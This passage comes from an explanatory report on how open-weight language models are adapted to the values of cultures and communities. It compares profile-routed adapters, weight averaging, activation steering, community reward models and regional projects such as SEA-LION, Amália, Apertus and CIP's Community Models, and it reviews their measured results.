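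A language model can represent more than a single bell curve, though. It can give one reply 60% of the time and a quite different one 40% of the time, and it can adapt its answers to a description of the user. When preference tuning fails a minority, it often gives nearly everyone the majority's reply rather than a midpoint between the groups. The theorem also assumes that differences between groups are far larger than differences within them, but Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey found that national preferences looked much alike. Mean collapse is a plausible danger, but the case for separating the weights depends on experiments.

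Sun and colleagues' system, CuMA, works in three steps:

1. It turns a user's profile into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand," and an embedding model converts the sentence into a list of numbers.
2. A small network called a router combines these numbers with the chat model's internal state for the current token and scores eight adapters.
3. The two adapters with the highest scores modify the model's computation, each in proportion to its score.

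The researchers train the router and adapters together while keeping the release's own weights frozen. The router learns which combinations of adapters work, so nobody assigns an adapter to Thailand or to Buddhists. Different demographic groups shared an average of 76.4% of their adapters on mathematics problems, but only 18.2% on questions about values.

The researchers tested CuMA on three datasets. WorldValuesBench asks a model to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from their profile. On Community Alignment, the model predicts which of four replies a person chose. On Community Alignment and PRISM, the model also writes replies, and GPT-4o judges whether they suit the user's profile better than the original model's replies do. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where a lower distance means a closer match to people's spread of answers:

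| Method | WorldValuesBench accuracy | WorldValuesBench distance | Community Alignment accuracy | Community Alignment win rate | PRISM win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7% | 0.385 | 31.2% | – | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 34.9% | 0.286 | 32.8% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.5% | 0.223 | 49.5% | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| Adapters routed by content alone (HydraLoRA) | 45.4% | 0.279 | 52.8% | 73.6% | 70.4% |
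| CuMA | 50.6% | 0.188 | 57.2% | 78.2% | 76.8% |

GPT-4o also supplied the rewards during training, which could have inflated these win rates. However, CuMA's win rates were almost as high (77.5% and 74.5%) when the researchers instead tuned it with DPO on people's recorded choices. Five researchers reviewed 100 samples and preferred CuMA's reply 74% of the time. They compared the replies with survey profiles of each culture, so the check did not test whether members of those cultures would like them.

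The profile accounts for only part of the gain. Removing it from the router reduced accuracy on WorldValuesBench from 50.6% to 47.1%, still well above prompting. Letting all eight adapters contribute to every token also reduced accuracy, to 48.1%, which supports the claim that some separation is useful.

CuMA gives a community less control than its modular design might suggest. Whoever trains the router and adapters controls the whole system, and a parish can't remove its own part and correct it because its values are spread across adapters that other groups also use.

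### Averaging separately tuned weights

When several copies of a model start from the same weights, a developer can tune each copy for a different purpose and then average their numbers. Ramé and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed tuning one copy for each reward and blending the copies afterwards:

blended weights = λ × weights of copy 1 + (1 − λ) × weights of copy 2

Changing λ, a number between 0 and 1, shifts the balance between the two rewards without more training. Ramé and colleagues hoped such methods would limit the "cultural hegemony of a few individuals" over AI systems.

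In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried combining separately trained preferences, using three opposing pairs. They tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one for each preference: writing for a schoolchild or a PhD student, being concise or thorough, and being friendly or unfriendly. To serve someone who wanted simple, concise and friendly replies, they averaged the weights of the three matching copies. The six copies cover eight combinations, and with ten pairs, 20 copies would cover 1,024.

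Excluding ties, human judges preferred the blended models in 62.5% of comparisons against the original model with the preferences in its prompt, but in only 43.8% against a single model trained on all eight combinations. Averaging reduced the training needed for new combinations, with some loss of quality.

Jang and colleagues never averaged opposites, such as the friendly and unfriendly copies. A reply can easily be both simple and friendly, but it is harder for one reply to satisfy both someone who wants a prayer and someone who wants no mention of religion. These experiments on style can't show whether a blend of a religious and a secular model would offer both kinds of comfort or do neither well.

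Adapters are harder to average than whole models. An adapter usually stores its change to a block of weights as the product of two thin matrices, B × A. Flipping the sign of every number in both matrices leaves the product unchanged, but averaging the original matrices with the flipped ones gives zero, so two adapters that make identical changes can cancel out. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) presents a method that rotates the adapters' components into matching positions before averaging them. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) reports that ordinary merging methods transfer poorly to adapters.

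A fixed blend applies to every request. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) instead uses small networks to set each layer's blend according to the prompt and the user's preferences. An evolutionary search finds a range of these networks for different trade-offs. A deployer could then give religious preferences more weight in condolences than in tax advice, without retuning the model.

### Activating values inside the model

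Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, add values to a model without fine-tuning it. They use activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it writes:

new internal state = old internal state + λ × value direction

The direction for a value such as tradition comes from comparing the model's internal states on pairs of texts that differ in their stance on that value. For each request, a small classifier then sets λ, the strength of the change, just high enough to express the value.

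VISPA's list of 31 values includes ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, six cultural dimensions such as individualism, and seven moral theories, among them Ubuntu and Confucianism. The rest are four concepts from AI safety, such as truthfulness, and four values chosen to broaden the list beyond Western traditions: face, karma, honour and spirituality.

For each request, a separate model scores the relevance of every value, and VISPA keeps the top six. The steered model writes one comment for each value, because combining several directions in a single reply makes its behaviour unstable. A main model then combines, chooses or averages the comments, much as in Modular Pluralism. The steered model must have open weights, but the main model can be hosted.

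On the health questions, VISPA covered more of the relevant values than Modular Pluralism with all seven main models. With ChatGPT, for example, it scored 34.9%, compared with 18.1% for Modular Pluralism. Its advantage over the plain instruction that Shetty and colleagues tested on the same questions was much smaller, between 2 and 3.5 percentage points for five of the seven models. VISPA did better at matching populations. On general survey and moral questions, its distance from people's answers was 0.25, compared with 0.56 for Modular Pluralism.

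Selecting relevant values made little difference to coverage. With Llama 2 7B, coverage was 34.0% with six random values and 35.9% with the six VISPA chose. One test case was about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The reference answer listed protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement, none of which specifically covers the environment or property.

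General values are also a poor substitute for a community's norms. Two Catholics may both value tradition but disagree about whether a hospital should mention prayer in a condolence letter. Zheng and colleagues note that their list may miss culturally specific values and that they tested VISPA only in English. A community can ask for a new value, but somebody must write the contrasting texts that define it.

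### Reward models for a subcommunity

A community could instead supply a reward model, which a deployer would use to tune the release. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, made such models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their method takes an existing reward model as a reference for mainstream preferences and compares its scores with the choices of each country's participants in PRISM. It discards pairs on which the two clearly agree, since these reveal little about the country, and then gives each remaining pair a weight:

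weight = exp((reference score of chosen reply − reference score of rejected reply) / β), with a maximum of 1

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model scores the reply that the participant rejected 0.32 higher than the one they chose, the same gap as in the earlier two-reply example. The pair then has a weight of 0.73. If the gap is 3, the weight is 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that extreme disagreements are more likely to be errors or biased preferences. But a community with firm minority convictions would also produce large gaps, and the method would give those convictions little weight.

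The gains were modest. On average across the seven countries, the smaller of two reward models predicted 58.6% of participants' choices before further training, 62.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.4% with the new method. The larger one scored 62.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% with the best version of the method.

The researchers also tested the smaller model only on pairs where a country's participants disagreed with the reference model. The best overall version predicted the participants' choice 28.7% of the time, so its choice still matched the reference model's on about seven pairs in ten. When the researchers filtered the data but left out the weights, this figure rose to 63.0%, but accuracy on all pairs fell to 46.9%, worse than chance. Oh and colleagues regard the low score on disputed pairs as protection against a skewed model, but a community might reasonably see it as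 a failure to learn how its preferences differ.

### Parts compared with regional variants

A releaser could avoid these mechanisms by publishing regional variants, which are complete copies of the model tuned for different countries. A deployer would download one and run it like any other model.

Publishing a separate model for each country does not guarantee that the models' values will differ as much as the countries' do. *PLURAL* (2026) tested such variants, using DPO on a global dataset of values. They fitted their target countries better in both automated and human evaluations, but remained much more alike than the countries are. Supervised fine-tuning preserved more of the difference between countries, but still only 30%. This may be because the variants shared a starting point, and tuning only multiplies the odds a model begins with.

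The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it needs | Who controls the values | Cost to run | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community models | Text from each community | Whoever trains each community model | The main model plus a comment from each community model | The main model ignores a comment, or the comment misses the subject |
| Adapters routed by profile | Profiles and answers from many groups at once | Whoever trains the router and adapters | Nearly three times the wait for the first token, then about a fifth slower | The profile predicts the wrong preference |
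| Averaged weights | Tuned copies that share a starting point | Whoever tunes the copies and sets the blend | The same as one model, if the blend is fixed | Changes cancel, or the blend suits nobody |
| Activated values | Open weights and contrasting texts for each value | Whoever writes the list of values | Six comments plus a final reply | The list lacks the value that matters |
| Community reward model | Members' choices between replies | Whoever trains the reward model and the deployer who uses it | Nothing extra once tuning is finished | Training discounts the most distinctive choices |
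| Full regional variants | Data and a tuning run for each region | Whoever publishes each variant | One model per request, but a full copy for each region | Minorities within the region disappear, or the variants stay too alike |

Adapters take up much less storage than separate full models. Ten regional variants of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 160 gigabytes at the usual precision. A single 16-gigabyte model with ten separate adapters, each of the ordinary size that Sun and colleagues used as a baseline, would take up about 16.6 gigabytes.

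The designs also differ in how easily a deployer can replace the shared model. Community models only pass text to the main model, so a deployer can switch to a newer main model and keep the same community models. Adapters and steering directions depend on the internal numbers of a particular model, so a new release may require new adapters and directions. With regional variants, the releaser would have to repeat every tuning run on the new model.

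For a hospital or broadcaster that serves one region, a full variant is probably the simpler choice if there is enough data to tune it well. Separate parts make more sense for a service whose users belong to many communities, since it can load one large model and swap only the part for each community.

### Who builds the part for a small group?

A small community may have few annotators, little digital text and no one who can train a model. Research based on existing datasets tends to leave such groups out. Oh and colleagues, for example, used only countries with more than 20 participants in PRISM.

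Outsiders can build the part instead, as Feng and colleagues did for Africa using an existing collection of texts about cultural norms. This is quick, but no one from the community has to approve the result.

Developers may also borrow preference data from other languages. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes models for speakers of Wolof, a language of Senegal and its neighbours. After teaching the models the language, the developers tried DPO on 233,804 preference pairs, 98% of them in English and none in Wolof. They wanted to strengthen general assistant skills, not to teach Wolof values. They also tested an equal average of the original, fine-tuned and preference-tuned weights to limit the loss of earlier abilities. A user of such a model could converse in Wolof but get replies that reflect mostly English-language preferences.

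A model can need separate data for a culture's language and its values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model tuned on English text with Japanese moral norms matched Japanese culture better than one tuned on Japanese text with Western norms. A small group would therefore still have to supply its own norms, but it could write them in whichever language has the best tools.

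*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes to get values from the pretrained model itself by searching for the set of judgements that fits together best for a given persona, with little or no human labelling. This could give a small group a useful first draft. However, most of what a model encodes about a small group may come from text by outsiders, so the judgements could be coherent and still reflect a stereotype. Members would need to check the draft before anyone used it.

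CuMA's router can instead send an unfamiliar profile to adapters that work for similar people. Its accuracy on profiles absent from training was 48.1%, slightly below its usual 50.6%. But these profiles were new combinations of traits such as age, gender and education within countries that the training data covered, so the result is little evidence of how CuMA would handle a culture missing from the data.

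### When a user fits two parts, or the wrong one

Many people belong to several communities. A Brazilian Catholic who has lived in France for thirty years might fit a Brazilian part, a Catholic part and a French one. In the steerable mode of Modular Pluralism, the main model would use one part's comment and ignore the others. In the Overton mode, it would summarise them all, though perhaps none would describe her view. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people with overlapping identities could pose new difficulties.

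CuMA handles this case better in principle, because its router uses the whole profile and can combine two adapters. But for a rare combination, it has to generalise from people who share only some of her traits. Averaging a Brazilian and a French model assumes that her preferences lie between the two, but migrants may hold views uncommon in both countries. Brodkey and colleagues' method for overlapping groups can protect her only if somebody has listed a group that reflects her views.

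Routing by profile also works only if the profile predicts what a person wants. CuMA's profiles include age, education, religion and employment as well as nationality, yet CuMA still predicted only about half of people's answers to the World Values Survey. Better training might raise that figure, but a router that uses only the profile can't give two people with identical profiles the different replies they want.

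In the earlier bereavement example, a router must identify users' groups correctly more than 60% of the time to do better than a model that ignores the profile. Such a model, always giving the secular reply, suits the 60% of users whose group leans that way. A router that is right 70% of the time gives 70% of users the reply their group leans towards. At 60%, it does no better than the secular default, and it also gives some secular users a prayer because of their nationality or surname.

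A service can avoid some of these errors by asking users what they want. Jang and colleagues designed their method around preferences that users state, so a bereaved person could request a message that mentions faith without revealing their nationality or ethnicity. This is harder when the message is for someone other than the user. A nurse writing to a bereaved family may know their religion but not whether they would want to read about it that week.

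## What have regional developers and communities built from open models?

Regional developers have mostly used open models to build models that write local languages better and contain more local knowledge. A few projects have also chosen their own values for their models, through a regional safety filter, a written charter or a vote among members. There is much less evidence that these value choices improve a model's replies for the people concerned than there is for the improvements in language.

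### Language, knowledge and values

Suppose a hospital in Lisbon wants a model to draft condolence letters. Writing them in European rather than Brazilian Portuguese is a matter of language. Many Portuguese Catholics hold a mass seven days after a death, and this custom is a matter of local knowledge. Whether to mention the mass to a family that has never brought up religion is a matter of values. Training on more Portuguese text will help with the language and probably with the custom. But Portuguese people disagree about when to mention religion, so more text can't settle that.

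A project that sets out only to add a language to a model may also change the model's values without anyone intending it. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media showed that adding training text can shift a model's political answers.

Language and knowledge can also come apart, as tests of Amália, a model backed by the Portuguese government, show. Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026), in *AMALIA Technical Report*, told several models to converse in European Portuguese and had Google's Gemini score how well they kept to it. They also gave the models multiple-choice questions from Portugal's national school exams:

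| Model | European Portuguese in conversation | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Amália 9B | 95.9 | 68.4% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 70.5 | 55.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.3 | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 82.8% |

Qwen mostly wrote Brazilian Portuguese despite the instruction, yet it did better than Amália on the Portuguese exams. The exams include mathematics and biology, so general ability explains part of Qwen's lead. Neither test measures whose values a model expresses.

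The main regional and community projects differ in where they started, where their values came from and what their developers have checked:

| Project | Starting point | Source of the values | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION (Southeast Asia) | Mostly models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia | Parent and teacher models, plus some regional preference data | Language, knowledge and a little on culturally fitting behaviour |
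| SEA-LION's safety filters | SEA-LION and Gemma models | AI labels, with a sample checked by native speakers | Agreement with human judgements of harm |
| Latam-GPT (Latin America) | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | The parent model and the developers' choice of data | The developers' account of its local knowledge |
| Amália (Portugal) | The European model EuroLLM 9B | Existing reward models and preference datasets | Language, knowledge and general safety |
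| Apertus (Switzerland) | Trained from scratch | A charter by the developers, applied by a Qwen model | Residents' agreement with the charter and AI-judged compliance |
| Community Models | An existing chat model, left unchanged | Principles that members proposed and voted on | Whether groups finished the process and used the result |

### Adding languages to an existing model

SEA-LION is a family of models from AI Singapore, a programme funded by Singapore's government. It has versions based on Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Nvidia's Nemotron and Apertus. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, describe how they made version 3 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. The Llama version went through six steps:

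1. Meta's chat model continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in computer code. The English was there partly to keep the model from losing earlier abilities.
2. The team fine-tuned it on about 9.5 million examples, mostly of mathematics, code and reasoning in English.
3. A further round used about 7.3 million examples. Gemma and Qwen models had generated 5 million of them in Southeast Asian languages.
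4. The team merged the weights from these stages, then merged in other tuned Llama models, including Meta's original chat model.
5. Preference tuning used the project's own dataset, SEA-Preference, and a method similar to DPO.
6. A last merge combined the preference-tuned model, the model from step 4 and, once again, Meta's chat model.

The developers tested each stage on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's benchmark for the region. It covers understanding, writing, reasoning, following instructions and conversation, and native speakers help to write or adapt the questions. A score near 0 means that a model did no better than guessing. These are the averages over Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil:

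| Stage | Llama version | Gemma version |
|---|---|---|
| Original company's chat model | 41.5 | 55.3 |
| After English fine-tuning | 50.8 | 56.6 |
| After regional fine-tuning | 59.5 | 66.7 |
| After merging, before preference tuning | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| After preference tuning | 51.3 | 69.4 |
| Final model | 61.8 | 69.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came before preference tuning. For the Llama version, preference tuning raised conversation scores in all three languages tested (Indonesian rose from 56.4 to 68.2) but lowered the overall average by almost 7 points. The last merge then raised the average by more than it had fallen.

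Meta's chat model was therefore used three times, once as the starting point and twice in merges. Ng and colleagues merged it back in to restore qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. The merges may also have restored some of Meta's value judgements, which SEA-HELM wasn't designed to detect.

For version 4 of SEA-LION, the developers trained Gemma 3 on about 500 billion more tokens and Qwen 3 on about 100 billion, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), which describes a competing Southeast Asian model. A version from May 2026 used no continued pretraining. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to match the word probabilities of a much larger Qwen model on regional examples. The developers then merged models to get the final weights. Alibaba made both Qwen models, so the result could plausibly express Alibaba's value judgements in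 better Burmese or Thai. AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to deployers.

The September 2026 models described in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) start from Nvidia's Nemotron 3. During fine-tuning, the model writes replies, and a larger Nemotron model supplies its probabilities for each token in them. The developers then merge the fine-tuned model with one of Nvidia's, as they did with Meta's.

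The 120-billion-parameter version scored 63.4 on SEA-HELM, up from 49.3 for its Nvidia parent. (SEA-HELM has changed since version 3, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.) The largest gains were in languages where the parent scored poorly. Burmese rose from 5.0 to 31.4 and Tamil from 21.8 to 56.4, while Indonesian, already strong, rose from 70.8 to 73.1.

The developers kept Nvidia's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which limits how much extra training data can help. It breaks Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A Tamil conversation therefore uses far more of the tokens the model can process at once, and the model learns less Tamil from each training token.

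One part of SEA-HELM, Kalahi, comes closer to measuring values. It tests whether a model responds to everyday situations in a way the community would find appropriate, and the developers designed those situations with native Filipino speakers. In the current edition, the model writes its own response and another model grades it against criteria for that situation. The 120-billion-parameter model's cultural score in Filipino rose from 53.1 to 71.7. But that score also includes a test of cultural knowledge, so the rise may have little to do with behaviour. Kalahi also covers only Filipino.

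Safety results were mixed. On a test of recognising culturally inappropriate prompts and replies, the same model's score rose from 0 to 65.6 in Tamil but fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss the decline in Indonesian.

### A regional definition of harm

Building a safety filter requires deciding what counts as harmful, so AI Singapore's work on filters involves values more directly. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained three models that check users' prompts and chatbots' replies in eight languages, including English. Their example is Songkran, the new year festival in Thailand and Myanmar. People in Myanmar bathe Buddha images at the beginning of the festival and people in Thailand do so at the end, so advice that suits one country can be inappropriate in the other.

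The researchers had too few native speakers to write a large dataset, so they had AI models write prompts and replies on 53 cultural topics, such as food, festivals and politics. A model then rated each item ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1). Items with an average rating below 0.33 were labelled safe, those above 0.66 harmful, and the rest sensitive. After filtering, about 870,000 examples remained for each language.

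Thirty-two native speakers who grew up in the region each checked 100 examples. They judged 79.5% to be correctly labelled and well written, and another 12.3% to be correctly labelled but awkwardly written. Only two of the reviewers were Thai and two Filipino, so the check provides little evidence about disagreement within those countries.

The SEA-Guard filters did best on a benchmark of Southeast Asian cultural content, though sometimes narrowly. A score of 100 means that a filter ranks every harmful item above every harmless one. On one set of prompts in regional languages, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 99.0 and Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 98.0. On a harder set, they scored 61.7 and 47.6, and Google's largest ShieldGemma scored 59.4. SEA-Guard's ratings also matched people's judgements of severity more closely than those of three rival filters. All of the filters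 had trouble with the middle category of sensitive but not clearly harmful items.

The researchers compared the filters with human judgements of what is harmful, so this is evidence about values. It also suggests that a regional definition of harm is more than a translation of a general one. In preliminary experiments, adding generic safety examples improved results on generic tests but worsened them on cultural content.

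Tasawong and colleagues started from general models rather than existing safety filters, because the filters' policies are opaque and might carry unknown biases. The same concern applies to the general models and to the models that wrote and labelled the data. A filter can also only block or flag a reply, so it can stop a chatbot from insulting a religious group but can't make it console a believer well.

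### Foundations for other developers

The developers of Latam-GPT and Amália intend them as foundations on which public bodies and companies can build their own services. Both teams started from an existing model.

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, leads Latam-GPT, which launched in February 2026. La Tercera's *LatamGPT* says the model was trained from the outset on Latin American information, but also that it was built on the "base architecture" of Llama 3.1, which leaves unclear whether CENIA reused Meta's weights or only its design. In an interview for El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026), CENIA's executive director, Rodrigo Durán, explained that the team added 300 billion tokens through continued pretraining, which means it kept Meta's weights and trained them further. Apertus, which has a model of the same size, was trained from scratch on 15 trillion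 tokens, 50 times as many.

Computer Weekly's *Latam-GPT* reports that the added text is in Spanish, Portuguese and English, and that the project obtained it under explicit permissions and licences. It covers subjects such as public policy, health, the arts and Indigenous peoples. The developers also generated synthetic text for subjects they found underrepresented. In AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* (2026), Gabriela Arriagada, who leads the project's ethics team, says that including Latin American culture means finding gaps in other models and gradually filling them.

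That mainly describes knowledge. The team did make some value judgements, such as removing discriminatory text and false news from the data, but deciding what to leave out of the training text is different from deciding how a model should answer a contested question. Institutions from 15 countries took part, so defining a set of Latin American values would also require a way to resolve their disagreements.

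Durán told La Tercera that Latam-GPT is weaker than other models at complex reasoning, but more accurate and less likely to make things up about Latin American culture, policy and literature. This is plausible given the data, though he gave no scores that an outsider could check.

The terms for building on Latam-GPT were still unclear in October 2026, when Microsoft agreed to provide $250,000 in cloud computing credits. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) notes that the agreement does not specify how others may modify or reuse the model. These terms matter almost as much as the model's abilities because it is meant as a foundation for others to build on.

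Portugal released the AI model Amália in July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, according to Sábado's *Governo quer contrariar tendência de importação de tecnologia crítica com IA Amália*. Its first uses include a museum guide, a lesson-planning assistant and decision support for the navy, according to CNA's *Portugal launches first open-source AI model, joining Europe's sovereignty push*.

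The team built Amália from EuroLLM, a European model that some of the team had also worked on. Simplício and colleagues, writing in March, before the final release, describe reworking the last phase of EuroLLM's pretraining. They used about 107 billion tokens, of which 5.8 billion, or roughly 5%, were newly added text from Portugal's national web archive. They excluded sites with Brazilian addresses to keep out Brazilian Portuguese. The model became much better at European Portuguese even though the new web text was a small share of the data in that phase.

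Diário de Notícias' *IA Amália já está disponível em código aberto* reports that the project also adjusted the model to Portuguese values and to the country's historical and social references. The March account of preference tuning gives only modest support for the claim about values. The team started with 200,000 prompts and used Amália to generate 32 replies to each. They selected the best and worst replies with an existing reward model and trained Amália to favour the best. This improved many results but hurt mathematics and instruction following, so the team added other data, including several public preference datasets. The final 478,000 pairs included a safety dataset designed for the Portuguese cultural context, which is the clearest regional element of the preference tuning.

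The tests of Amália covered language, knowledge and safety. After preference tuning, no more than 1.4% of harmful requests succeeded on any of the three safety tests. But the questions came from general safety benchmarks and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard judged the answers, so good results don't show that Portuguese users would prefer how Amália handles religion, family or politics.

### A national charter

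The developers of Apertus both trained their own base models and wrote down the values they wanted. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on text in 1,811 languages. The developers also made almost 47,000 fine-tuning examples in Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties.

Training from scratch gave the Swiss team control over its data, but its two base models scored lower than Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on the team's own test of Swiss regional knowledge. The Swiss models scored 62.1% and 60.2%, compared with 68.6% for Llama and 72.7% for Qwen.

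The team set out values for the model in the Swiss AI Charter, which is just over two pages long. It draws on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. Its 11 articles cover subjects such as preventing harm, respectful communication, resolving value conflicts, collective decision-making and human control over AI.

The team then asked 163 Swiss residents how far a chatbot should follow each article, and analysed the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. On average, 90.8% of answers were "always" or "usually", 3.0% were negative, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

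Hardly anyone in the survey objected, but most of the principles are general enough that people in many countries might agree with them, and the survey had no comparison group outside Switzerland. Residents ranked collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognisably Swiss article, among the least important. Respondents judged a finished text, so they could reject an article but not propose one.

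Agreement on a principle also leaves much open. Courtesy and respect for people's choices could support either the religious or the secular consolation. During training, a model had to turn the charter into a judgement on each reply:

1. Qwen3-32B, a chat model from Alibaba, picked out the ideologically controversial prompts in an existing preference dataset. The team then added prompts from two other collections, one of them PRISM, which brought the controversial set to 72,698. The chosen classifier matched human labels 73% of the time, while two human labellers agreed with each other 66% of the time.
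2. Several Llama and Qwen models answered the controversial prompts in different personas, one of them based on the charter. Apertus wrote ten more replies to each.
3. The same Qwen model read the full charter and rated each reply from 1 to 9, without explaining its choice. The score averaged the possible ratings by their probability, so 70% on 7 and 30% on 8 gave 7.3.
4. Training rewarded a reply according to how many of Apertus's own ten replies it matched or beat.

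A reward model built on Llama supplied the scores for all other prompts. If Qwen failed to recognise a contested question as controversial, the reward model therefore scored it without the charter. The team also put a summary of the charter in its recommended system prompt, which deployers can delete.

In the current release, Apertus 1.5, the judge comments on replies instead of only scoring them. Only the smaller model was released with this training, and it followed the charter better afterwards. This is direct evidence that a written charter can change a model's behaviour. However, an AI judged the compliance, so nobody yet knows whether Swiss residents who approved the principles would also approve of the replies.

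### Constitutions written by the users

Hernández-Cano and colleagues planned to invite other institutions and communities to help revise the charter. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public participation in AI, has gone further by letting communities write the principles themselves. It earlier worked with Anthropic to fine-tune a Claude model on principles from a representative sample of Americans. CIP's *Community Models* describes a later version of this process that any group can use with an open model.

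Members propose principles on a website and vote on each other's proposals. The software groups people who tend to vote alike, then keeps only principles with high support in every group. CIP calls this rule group-aware consensus and intends it to prevent a majority from overruling everyone else.

For example, a community might have 60 secular and 40 religious members. If 90% of the secular members and 20% of the religious members support a rule never to mention religion unless the user does, the rule has 62% support overall. It would pass a majority vote but fail under group-aware consensus. A rule to ask whether the user would welcome a religious message would probably pass if 80% of each group supported it.

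The method tends to select principles that avoid a disagreement or offer a fair way to handle it. That is often sensible, but where no principle passes, the constitution has no guidance and the underlying model's default values still apply. The original developer may therefore have more influence than the members on the most divisive questions. The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups, because each group can block a principle.

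The finished constitution guides the model without changing its weights. For each question, the model identifies the principles that apply, drafts a reply, checks the draft against the constitution and revises it. The community can therefore amend its constitution without retraining the model, though every reply takes several rounds of computation.

CIP tried this with several communities and describes three of them:

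- **Sri Lankan journalists** who cover technology policy wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Their constitution emphasised knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law and explanations with local examples.
- **Nigerian digital influencers** wanted help with privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. The model was to flag ethical problems, respect the country's different religious norms and suggest local solutions before outside ones.
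- **Second Life Project**, a community of people returning from long prison terms, wanted somewhere to ask questions they couldn't safely ask elsewhere. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass conversations on to parole agents, and standard advice can put former prisoners at risk. Their constitution told the model to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer.

The journalists' requests were largely about language and knowledge. Language was hardly a problem for Second Life's members, who needed a model that took account of how parole works and prioritized their legal safety. Ordinary advice to be open with a therapist might not do this. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this need.

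All three groups completed the process and deployed their models, but members made little use of them. CIP thinks this was mainly because the models were personal assistants. Someone who uses a chatbot for their own tasks can tell it what they want, so a constitution agreed with other people adds little. CIP expects collective rules to matter more in systems that individuals can't change with a prompt, such as a school district's AI tutors, a hospital's triage system or a court's legal tools.

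The argument is reasonable, since a patient can't rewrite the system prompt of a triage system. It is compatible with the weak results of cultural prompting because those tests mostly used a label to predict a whole group's answers, whereas a person can correct a chatbot until it gives them what they want.

The experiment doesn't establish the explanation, though. CIP didn't test an institutional system, and it reports no usage figures or comparison with an ordinary chatbot. It also mentions other likely causes, such as the lack of a plan for distributing the models and the difficulty of competing with ChatGPT on usefulness. It doesn't report whether the constitutions brought replies closer to members' values, so the project is evidence about how groups can choose values but not yet about how well a model follows them.

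CIP also found that people easily agree on broad values, such as being fair, but have more trouble describing what a model should do differently. It suggests that future projects start with prompts that existing models get wrong for a particular community. Second Life's rule about parole officers is specific enough to test, because anyone can read a reply and check whether it recommends a lawyer first.

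## How much of the original release survives local fine-tuning?

A local model tends to keep the original model's answers on subjects that the local developer didn't train it on, but how much it keeps varies widely. In one test, four Japanese models built on Alibaba's Qwen refused or hedged on between 0% and 36% of the same politically sensitive questions. A model's language and stated purpose don't reliably predict what it has kept, so a deployer has to test for it.

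### Why subjects outside the training data change little

Suppose the Lisbon hospital fine-tunes an open chat model on 20,000 Portuguese messages about appointments, test results and discharge. Training on each example adjusts the weights to make its reply more likely. No example deals with a border dispute or a death in the family, so the training doesn't push the model towards a particular answer on either. If the parent model consoles bereaved people without mentioning religion, the hospital's version will probably still do so, but in better Portuguese.

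Training on one subject can still alter replies on another, because the same weights produce both. The size of this side effect depends on how similarly the model processes prompts on the two subjects, which a developer can't see by reading the training data. The unplanned rise in Apertus's refusals was one such side effect.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how ordinary training data affect a model's values. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written everyday instructions, the average probability of a supportive answer on immigration rose by 15 percentage points. Developers use Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, and few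 would expect it to change their answers on immigration.

### What further training wears away

The parent's chat tuning can also fade when somebody trains the model further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity, because a tuned model tends to spring back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training text. The model has limited capacity, so when new data arrive, it gives up more of its fit to small datasets than to large ones. In simplified form:

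loss of fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

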